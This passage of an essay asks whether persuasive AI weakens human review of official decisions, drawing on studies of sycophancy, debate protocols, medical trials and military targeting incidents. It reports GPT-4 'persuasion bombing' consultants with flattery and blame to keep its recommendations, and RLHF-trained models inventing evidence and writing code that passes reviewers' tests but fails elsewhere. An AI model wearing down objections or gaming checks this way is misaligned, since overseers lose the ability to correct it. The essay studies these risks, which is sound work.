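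None of these experiments measured an expert official deciding a case within their own field. Participants mostly gave opinions on national policy, with no file to check, no rules to apply and nobody waiting for a payment. The quiz came closer, because its questions had right answers and mistakes cost money, but the people taking it were not specialists. Knowledge may help people resist persuasion, since the AI's lead over human persuaders in the contest was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But both groups were members of the public, and following the news about housing gives someone much less expertise than ruling on hundreds of benefit appeals.

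## Can the person checking an AI be talked out of an objection?

Management consultants resemble Nevada's referees more than quiz players do, because questioning a recommendation is part of their job. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, examines what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) questioned answers from OpenAI's GPT-4. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, according to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify a suggestion, and classified the persuasive tactics in its replies.

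Walsh counts 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's output, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants in the study. The figures would be consistent if only 72 of the 244 questioned the model. In that case, most of the group never raised an objection, which would be a bigger problem for oversight than GPT-4's replies.

When a consultant did question a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to keep it. At first it added statistics and other support for its original conclusion. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised more effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion. If the questions continued, it used a wider range of appeals, including claims about its own credibility, restatements of its logic and attempts to build rapport. In one reply it blamed the user, writing "it seems you did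 not provide any financial data". The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

In the political experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people. These consultants had only asked for help with a business problem, so the study suggests that a model can talk its overseer out of an objection without being told to.

The logs don't show how often this worked. Measuring that would require a comparison group whose model answered the same challenges neutrally, and a count of the people in each group who dropped a sound objection. Walsh reports no such figure. Randazzo says a user may be persuaded, "or just simply beaten down enough", to accept the output, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says the flood of data "could overwhelm" users. Both claims are plausible, but they describe a danger, not a measured result.

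In an earlier experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and an overlapping team of colleagues gave BCG consultants what appears to be the same case. They chose it because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Some may have argued with GPT-4 and been persuaded, and others may have just copied its answer.

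Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, that the task may not have had a correct answer, and that a student might also reasonably defend an answer against a professor. The model's age is a serious limitation, since developers have replaced GPT-4 several times. The second objection seems weaker, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues graded their consultants' answers as right or wrong. Downes is also right that defending an answer isn't a fault in itself. A referee who has misread a sound draft ruling is better off if the model explains why the ruling is sound.

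### Standing firm and giving way

The outcome depends on whether the model concedes more often to sound objections than to mistaken ones. Suppose a referee raises 100 objections to a model's draft rulings, of which 30 are sound and 70 are mistaken, and always accepts the model's reply. If the model defends every draft, 30 wrong rulings remain. If it always concedes, those 30 are corrected but 70 correct rulings become wrong. If it concedes to 80% of the sound objections and 20% of the mistaken ones, 6 wrong rulings remain and 14 correct ones become wrong, for a total of 20 errors.

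Tests have found that many models give way too easily. When Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged models' answers to questions in *Are You Sure?* (2023), the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions. The models moved to a correct answer in about 44% of cases and to a wrong one in about 15%. Rebuttals that cited sources most often moved them to wrong answers.

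The same model can hold to its answers too firmly and also give them up too easily. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked models a question, gave them advice from another model, and let them answer again. The models were more reluctant to change their first answer when they could see it, but they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Whether a model keeps its answer or gives way may therefore depend on how the office sets up the conversation, for example on whether the referee raises her objection in the same chat or a new one.

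All these models are now old, and developers have treated excessive agreement as a defect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model sycophantic. Training a model to resist pressure could bring back the behaviour the consultants encountered, unless the model also gets better at telling good objections from bad ones.

### Reasons attached to a wrong answer

The reasons in a draft can also persuade an overseer before she raises any objection. To measure their effect, researchers have to keep the recommendation the same and vary only whether it includes reasons.

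In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 589 people to judge 20 items each, many of them news headlines. Some participants saw only an AI's verdict that an item was true or false, and others also saw an explanation. When the verdict was wrong, people who also saw a misleading explanation were more likely to believe false headlines and doubt true ones than people who saw only the verdict. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less convincing. People more inclined to think analytically were not reliably better protected.

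The researchers had made the model write deceptive explanations, which an office wouldn't do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues used a more ordinary setting, in which 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made participants more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. They followed wrong answers less often when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations from older AI systems also made people more likely to accept a recommendation regardless of its quality.

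Explanations can have the opposite effect if they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people in total solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Large mazes take effort to solve, so people were tempted to accept the AI's answer. When the maze was hard, an explanation that was easy to check against it reduced this over-reliance. An explanation that took as much effort to check as solving the maze helped much less. People also relied less on wrong advice when they earned more for being right.

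These results are consistent if people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. When a draft ruling cites a page of the hearing record, the referee can turn to that page, so the draft is like an easily checked path through the maze. She has nothing similar to look up when a draft calls a delay "unreasonable" and gives three fluent paragraphs of reasons.

Training a model on people's ratings, known as RLHF, can make its wrong answers more convincing even if nobody intends it. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave reviewers between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which reviewers approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for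 computer programs.

The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed in other cases. Wen and colleagues used small models, and training methods have changed considerably since 2024, so their figures don't apply directly to current systems. Their reviewers also had limited time. With an afternoon for each answer, they might have caught many more of the errors, so haste may explain part of the result.

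### Doctors given wrong advice

Unlike the political experiments, trials in medicine test people on decisions within their own profession. They also show how much damage wrong advice can do when no argument comes with it.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms and assign each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Each mammogram came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI, and some suggestions were wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians why patients were struggling to breathe. Some cases included the output of a deliberately biased AI, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was over 80. Some clinicians also saw which areas of the X-ray had influenced the AI.

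Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from the language model GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate.

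| Trial | What the doctors saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | A category, with no reasons | Inexperienced readers were right 80% of the time with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice; very experienced readers, 82% and 46% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | A biased diagnosis, with no explanation | Accuracy fell from 73% without AI to about 62% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | The same, with areas of the X-ray highlighted | Accuracy fell from 73% to about 64% |
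| Qazi and colleagues | Advice written by GPT-4o | Average score of 85% with correct advice and 73% when half of the cases had errors |
| Rosbach and colleagues | A percentage, after the doctor's own estimate | Wrong advice overturned 7% of correct first estimates |

Dratsch and Qazi compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so the gaps they found include both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues also measured accuracy without AI, so the fall of about 11 points they found is a better estimate of the harm. Highlighting the X-ray made no clear difference either way, even though it could have alerted clinicians that the AI was using irrelevant features.

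Rosbach and colleagues come closest to measuring how often experts abandon a sound judgement, because they recorded what each expert thought before seeing the advice. The rate they found, 7%, is far smaller than the effect among the radiologists, who saw the suggestion straight away. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but people may well defend an opinion more firmly once they have committed to it than while they are still forming it. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make their consequences worse.

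Doctors can also ignore good advice. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who used their normal resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the second group. A reviewer who resisted every suggestion could not be talked out of an objection, but would lose most of the tool's value.

None of these trials measured what happens when a doctor objects and the model answers. The quiz experiment did include live argument, but not with specialists, and Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. An earlier version of that paper, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people may have learned to recognise Claude's style, or that its novelty wore off. If so, a referee who used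 the same tool every day might become harder to persuade. Skip Daly, the Nevada senator, expected familiarity to make referees more comfortable instead. Both could happen, since a referee might learn to discount the model's rhetoric and still stop reading its drafts closely.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report written with the help of a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

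Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

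CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that CNN's account also doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used the AI to reach the conclusion or how officials discovered the error. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

Keating sees a textbook case of automation bias. That describes the analyst, who apparently passed on the chatbot's conclusion without checking it, much better than it describes the officials who received the report. They trusted a document that looked like other intelligence reports, and they seem to have learned only at the last moment that a machine had helped to produce it.

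Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the chatbot talked anyone out of an objection. Poor staff work, which AI made easier to do and harder to notice, fits the accounts best. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources.

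Intelligence agencies use standard formats partly so that readers can find and judge the evidence quickly. The right format was also some evidence that a report's writer knew the procedure and had spent time on it. It is weaker evidence now that a chatbot can put a mistaken finding into that format in seconds. Even so, a closer look was enough to expose the error. The failure was one of haste, because the report would probably have done little harm if officials had checked it before sending aircraft.

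### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) puts it at 175 or more. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, 2026) quotes Iranian state media's figures of 168 children and 14 adults.

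The intended target was a Revolutionary Guard naval base beside the school. According to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on CNN's findings, 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, satellite images showed the school and the base on the same site in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 showed people playing in the yard. Some of the target data the military used in February was about ten years old.

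Two military databases had marked the information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. Senior Pentagon officials were pressing for targets quickly, so staff first updated the entries for those they considered most dangerous, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many other entries, including the one for the site in Minab, were still out of date when the war began. Sources quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* said that commanders went ahead despite the warnings out of "expediency".

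AI's role is less clear. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that uses AI to combine intelligence and manage strikes. O'Connor notes that press reports have blamed over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. But the published accounts don't establish whether Maven recommended the site, or what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens.

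An official investigation might answer those questions. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had still not released them in late November. CNN also reported that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An American official replied that the independent investigation had replaced it and that the failures behind the strike went back years.

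On present evidence, automation bias explains at most part of what happened, because the databases had flagged the problem and commanders disregarded the warning. No report describes an officer who objected to the target and then gave way to an AI's argument. Bad staff work under time pressure is again the best explanation, though it would need revising if the investigation found that reviewers saw a confident recommendation from Maven with no sign of the databases' warnings.

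Forces without modern AI have made comparable mistakes. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies existing tasks. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, added that people have very little time to review each target. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that no evidence supports claims that Maven made targeting more accurate. But heavier bombing could also cause a rise in deaths, so the rise alone doesn't show that AI made each strike less accurate.

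A stronger military example of automation bias comes from Gaza. Keating cites the Israeli magazine *+972*, which reported that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, even though the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Lavender produced a score rather than an argument, so it could not have talked anyone out of an objection.

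After the Minab strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Keating. This could catch old data that nobody has noticed, but in February commanders had a warning and went ahead anyway.

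## Does persuasiveness make it a different kind of risk?

The military cases don't show an AI arguing an official out of a sound objection, so the claim that persuasive AI is a new kind of risk rests mainly on four arguments about what would happen if an AI could do this. A persuasive delegate would weaken the check on itself and gain control without anyone deciding to hand it over. It could also change what its principal wants, and it could advise many principals at once.

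Each of these arguments has to identify something that persuasive people couldn't already do. Rulers have always had persuasive courtiers, and companies have long had persuasive consultants and staff. Machiavelli gave a chapter of *The Prince* to avoiding flatterers. Robert Lund dropped a sound objection to the Challenger launch after a few hours of argument and pressure, and Australian officials twice persuaded the Ombudsman to drop a sound objection about Robodebt.

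### A check that gets weaker

Suppose an office receives 1,000 recommendations from a system, and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong ones lets 20 through. If the system defends its recommendations so well that she catches only 30%, she lets 35 through. To get back to 20, the persuasive system would have to make fewer mistakes to begin with:

1,000 × error rate × 0.7 = 20, so the error rate must be about 2.9%.

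The office would not see the problem in its records. The reviewer used to overrule 30 recommendations and now overrules 15. If the office judges the system by how often reviewers correct it, it would think the system's error rate had halved, and might then cut the time it allows for reviews.

The best reply is that the example leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose she also wrongly overrules 4% of the 950 correct recommendations, adding 38 errors. If the system's explanations halve that number, they prevent 19 errors, more than the 15 that its persuasiveness added. In the quiz experiment, people's scores rose by 12 points when Claude argued for the right answer and fell by 15 when it argued for the wrong one. On those figures, Claude would have raised scores overall if it had argued for the right answer more than about 56% of the time. A persuasive system can therefore make reviewers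 worse at catching its mistakes and still improve the office's decisions overall.

A reviewer with an objection may be especially exposed to AI persuasion. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI led human persuaders by 8.7 points among listeners who started out relatively opposed to the policy and by 3.7 points among those relatively favourable to it. They caution that people who already agree have less room to move.

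Persuasiveness alone doesn't meet the test for a difference in kind. Reviewers gave in to persuasive arguments long before language models existed, and more time might help them resist. Persuasiveness would meet the test if reviewers who resisted a colleague gave in to a model that made the same case at the same pace, but no experiment has compared the two.

### How far can an interested adviser mislead?

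Economists have studied this question since *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) modelled a well-informed adviser whose interests differ from the decision-maker's. They call the model "cheap talk" because the adviser can send any message without penalty. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through a simple version, which we can put in terms of a budget.

A minister has to choose a flood-defence budget between £0 and £100 million. An agency knows the right amount, while the minister knows only that every amount is equally likely. The agency always wants £10 million more than the right amount, and the minister knows this. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the budget and the amount they want.

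If the minister believed whatever figure the agency gave, the agency would add £10 million to it, so he can't trust an exact figure. But he can trust a rough answer. Suppose the agency says only whether the right amount is below or above £30 million. If it says "below", he spends £15 million, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", he spends £65 million. When the right amount is exactly £30 million, the agency would like £40 million, which is £25 million away from both budgets, so it has no preference between them. When the right amount is lower, the agency prefers the smaller budget, and when it is higher, the larger one, so it never gains by lying.

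In general, the dividing line is £50 million minus twice the agency's bias. With a bias of only £2 million, the agency could credibly report which of five ranges the amount fell into. With a bias of £25 million or more, nothing it said would be credible, and the minister would spend £50 million regardless.

Eloquence makes no difference in this model. The minister considers only what a message implies given the agency's interests, so on average he does at least as well as he would without an adviser. This is the best theoretical support for the view that persuasive AI adds nothing new. But the result depends on the minister knowing which way the adviser is biased and by how much. A minister can guess that an agency wants a bigger budget, whereas an overseer can't guess a language model's aims so easily because models differ so much, as the cheating experiments showed.

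A model trained on people's approval may learn to get its answers accepted whether or not they are right. The lecture describes a similar problem in hiring. If an employer asks applicants whether they are good workers, they will all say yes, so the employer learns nothing. A rational reviewer would ignore such a model's assurances and consider only the evidence she could check. Real reviewers seem to be less strict, since training models on people's ratings has led reviewers to approve more wrong answers.

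The theory is too pessimistic in one respect. It assumes that nobody can verify the adviser's message, but a referee can look up a page that a draft ruling cites.

### Convicting 60% when 30% are guilty

An adviser can also steer a decision without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the result in full.

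With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. The prosecutor does best with a deliberately imprecise investigation that produces evidence against all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 defendants are guilty, and she convicts them all. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

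The judge has made no mistake in her reasoning, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Yet she is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without any evidence, so only the prosecutor has benefited from the investigation. She could protect herself with a higher standard of proof. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could get only about 3 innocent people convicted along with the 30 guilty ones.

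The example assumes that the prosecutor has to stick to his chosen investigation and report what it finds. The first requirement fits a language model better than a human adviser. A trained model has the same tendencies on every file until its supplier updates it, much like the rating agency Kamenica and Gentzkow mention, which fixes its scoring procedure in advance. An office could learn which facts the model tends to leave out by testing it on files with known contents. But nothing ensures that a model's reports are true, and many of the models' claims in the political experiments were false.

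Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can't make such a commitment never gains more than one who can, so the 60% is an upper limit. But this limit holds only if the judge understands how the evidence reached her. If she wrongly believed that the investigation was perfect, a prosecutor who could lie would report that everyone was guilty, and she would convict all 100. A referee who doesn't know how a model selects its facts could make the same mistake. She has some protection, though, because she can read the hearing record herself, while the prosecutor controls all the evidence the judge sees.

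In the theory, persuasion also can't change a rational person's average belief, however the investigation is designed. The judge ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and 0% sure in 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, models could raise or lower people's average belief in the same theory, depending on their instructions. The participants either didn't reason like the judge or didn't know what the model was trying to do, and a reviewer may not know that either.

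People have long chosen evidence selectively, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's other examples include lobbyists and tobacco companies that commission health studies. The practice isn't a new kind of risk just because a model does it. But the theory shows that catching false statements would not be enough to keep a principal in control.

### Authority that nobody handed over

When a legislature delegates a decision by statute, its members can debate the transfer and later reverse it. If an official always ends up agreeing with a persuasive adviser, the adviser can gain what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, or effective control over decisions, without a formal transfer.

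Deimen and Szalay (2017) help explain why it matters whether an expert advises or decides. In their model, the expert chooses what to find out. If he makes the decision, he learns what serves his own interests and acts on it. If he has to convince a decision-maker who discounts self-serving advice, he may do better to learn things that are useful to both of them, and in those cases she is better off taking advice than delegating. She gains only because she is hard to convince. If she accepted whatever the expert proposed, she would lose that benefit while still appearing only to take advice.

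Relying on advisers in this way is normal in government. *Advice and Competence* (2025) notes that leaders often have to depend on officials who are better placed to develop expertise. Aghion and Tirole describe real authority passing to human subordinates, so this shift in authority isn't new. The introduction of an AI system isn't always hidden from debate either, since Nevada's legislators questioned the appeals tool before it went into use. The argument is stronger where nobody approved the use of AI, as when an official privately consults a chatbot and passes on its view as her own.

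Another reply is that leaders will refuse to give up the decisions that matter most. Singer (2026) argues this about nuclear weapons in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. In a King's College London study, language models playing out international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Singer, a political scientist who writes about the future of war, thinks such simulations have little to do with how leaders behave. He argues that politicians trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, that voters would punish any who tried, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. He cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

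This is a good argument against a formal handover. Singer also says that leaders would not "blindly follow its advice contrary to their own judgment". But a leader who has been persuaded isn't acting against her own judgement, because her judgement has changed. A reader commenting on the article asks whether a leader with access to the best adviser ever would really not consult it, even as one adviser among many. Singer could be right about who gives the order even if the AI's reasoning led to it.

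By the test, this argument mostly describes an old problem. Slowing a model down would help where authority had shifted because the principal was overloaded or in a hurry. It would help less where she had come to trust the adviser, but such trust isn't new either, since ministers also come to trust their officials.

### Changing what the principal wants

Suppose a referee believes that claimants should get the benefit of the doubt. After a year of reading a language model's well-argued drafts, she comes to think that doubtful claims should fail. She now sincerely agrees with more of the drafts. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this raises α, which measures how closely the delegate's interests match the principal's, but only because the principal's have changed. She can't detect the change by checking the drafts against her preferences, because those preferences have shifted.

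Neither theory of advice covers this case. Crawford and Sobel keep both sides' preferences fixed, and Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly rule out a sender who can alter the receiver's payoffs. In their example, the prosecutor can change what the judge believes about a defendant, but he can't make her care less about convicting innocent people.

The evidence is also limited. Opinions on policy combine beliefs about facts with preferences about outcomes, and the persuasion experiments mostly measured the two together. Most of the effect of a single conversation disappeared within months, but a referee would deal with the same model every working day. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future research.

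Changing someone's mind can also help them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. If a minister opposes a vaccine because she has been misinformed about its side effects, a model that corrects her helps her protect people's health, which was already her goal. A rule against AI changing anyone's mind would also prevent such corrections.

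The reply works best for beliefs, because they can be true or false. It works less well for the referee, who may have learned no new facts and may only have started to give one kind of mistake more weight than another. The later conspiracy experiments also showed that whether persuasion corrects people or misleads them depends a good deal on who writes the model's instructions.

Slowing the model might not prevent a change that takes a year, so this argument passes one part of the test. But people already change one another's aims in this way. British politicians say a minister has "gone native" when she adopts the outlook of the department she was supposed to direct.

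### One adviser in many offices

A language model can advise thousands of officials at once, while a department that wins over its minister has persuaded only one person. If the model is biased, the same bias affects its advice in every office. Suppose 10,000 borderline appeals come up in a year. Human advisers have different biases, so their effects partly cancel out across the country. A single model that makes refusal 5 percentage points more likely would turn about 500 successful appeals into refusals, and each official would see only a handful of the borderline cases.

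Hackenburg and colleagues are also concerned that the company supplying an AI could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to it. They point out that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals. It could leave people better informed too, if the AI is more accurate than the persuasion it replaces. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

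Robodebt's formula also reached many people but had no way to persuade them, while a persuasive official can argue with only a few people at a time. Credit-rating agencies may be the closest precedent for an adviser that is both persuasive and widely used. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors around the world relied on three agencies, which gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. But a rating agency publishes a grade and a report, and doesn't answer each investor's doubts individually.

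This argument comes closest to passing the test. A referee who is unsure about a ruling can ask how other offices have decided the same point, which is a useful check if they reached their views separately. If the same model drafted their rulings and answered their objections, she can learn very little from their agreement, and she may not know that they used it. Limiting every office to one draft a day would not make their views more independent. Offices could use models from different companies, but those models make many of the same mistakes.

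### Can a rival adviser expose the first?

Courts usually hear from the defense as well as the prosecutor. A second adviser with the opposite interest has a reason to point out what the first one left out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI systems, in which two models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model judges between them. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

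More advisers don't always help, even in theory. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when advisers have to pay to disclose evidence, each may disclose less because others are disclosing too, which can leave the person deciding worse off.

The most recent experiments with human judges are fairly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Some participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending a different statement. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, which was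 as likely to be false as true.

Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. With the single adviser, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers after a debate, giving more weight to more confident answers, the groups were right 65.3% of the time.

These results support the reply but don't settle the matter. People who had read a debate were still wrong about two times in five, compared with half the time for guessing. The debate group also started below 50%, so some of its improvement may just be a return to average. Each group had fewer than a hundred people, so chance could explain the gap between their final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%.

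Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of models discuss the debates. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. If an office used copies of one model to check one another, discussion could therefore lead them to drop correct objections.

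*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The strong model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models tested, and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked far less once a critic was present and treated its opinion as evidence.

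Letting the two sides answer each other had no measurable benefit, so one independent critique was enough. Without a critic, judges who heard the first model defend its answer were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. This supports the argument that a persuasive delegate weakens the check on its decisions, at least when the checker is also a model.

Rival advisers therefore work best where the judge can verify what they say. In a coding problem, the critic can supply an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can confirm the failure. In a benefits appeal, a critic could point to a page of the hearing record that the draft ignored, but not to anything that settled whether a delay was "unreasonable".

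### What if the advantage is only volume?

When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as an expert debater, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. This is the strongest evidence that persuasive AI is only a faster version of familiar human persuasion. By the test, an advantage is a difference of degree if it disappears when the delegate slows down.

Even when slowed down, the AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters. An office using the slowed-down model would have an advocate of that quality defending every draft. People that persuasive are rare and expensive, and few offices have ever had one arguing with every reviewer. The model would therefore make persuasive advisers much more common, without being a new kind of adviser.

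A model that makes more claims also gives its reviewer more to check. If each claim takes two minutes to check, the roughly 37 that an unrestricted model made in a conversation would take her about 74 minutes, and the 12 from a restricted model would take 24. Nevada expects a review to last at most half an hour, in which she could check all of the restricted model's claims but only 15 of the unrestricted model's. A colleague has to spend time finding and writing down each additional claim, while a model can add one with almost no effort, and the reviewer needs just as long to check it.

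An office could fix this by limiting how many claims a draft may contain. Making the model pause between messages would help less, because the reviewer would still have 37 claims to check. But the reviewer may not be able to set such a limit herself, because her manager decides how many cases she must finish, the supplier has a say in how long the drafts are, and the office probably bought the tool to save time. A legislature could require shorter drafts in benefit appeals, but an army that expects its enemy to use the same technology at full speed would find it much harder to limit its own use. In that setting, describing the AI as "only faster" is correct about the cause of the problem, but it doesn't make the problem easier to solve.

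A language model's speed might also defeat the old check of questioning. Questioning an official works partly because people run out of time, patience or things to say, which tends to expose a weak case. A model answers in under a second for as long as the questions continue, so a reviewer who waits for it to run out of arguments will probably give up first. She can still refuse to sign without answering its last point, if her office accepts a refusal that she can't fully defend.

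## Which checks on officials and procedures still work on AI?

A rule that lets a reviewer refuse without winning the argument is a rule about who has to convince whom. Governments have many such rules because they have long had to control officials who know more than the people in charge of them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in American administrative law, which governs how agencies use their powers. An agency usually knows its field better than the legislature that created it, and its aims may drift from the legislature's.

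The law deals with this mostly by controlling how an agency decides. Congress must state a principle for the agency to follow and be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. The agency must give its true reasons, consider the evidence and respond to public comments. A judge who knows little about air pollution can still check whether the agency did these things. Caputo thinks similar rules could make it safer to delegate to AI. For example, a model might propose when a company should run a full safety evaluation of a new AI system, provided the model had clear guidance and an accountable person could reject the proposal. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and doesn't test it. The rules were also developed for human officials, so it matters what each rule assumes about the delegate.

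### Reasons that cost nothing to write

Requiring officials to give reasons works partly because giving reasons takes effort. An official who has to explain a refusal must read the file, and if she can't find a decent explanation, she may change her mind. A language model can write a fluent explanation for either outcome in seconds, so an explanation is no longer much evidence that anyone read the file and thought through the decision.

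American courts also require an agency's actual reasons and reject justifications it thinks up afterwards. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's workings could one day reveal its actual reasons better than anyone can discover an official's. At present, a model's stated reasons often don't reflect how it reached its answer, so asking for its actual reasons may just produce another plausible explanation.

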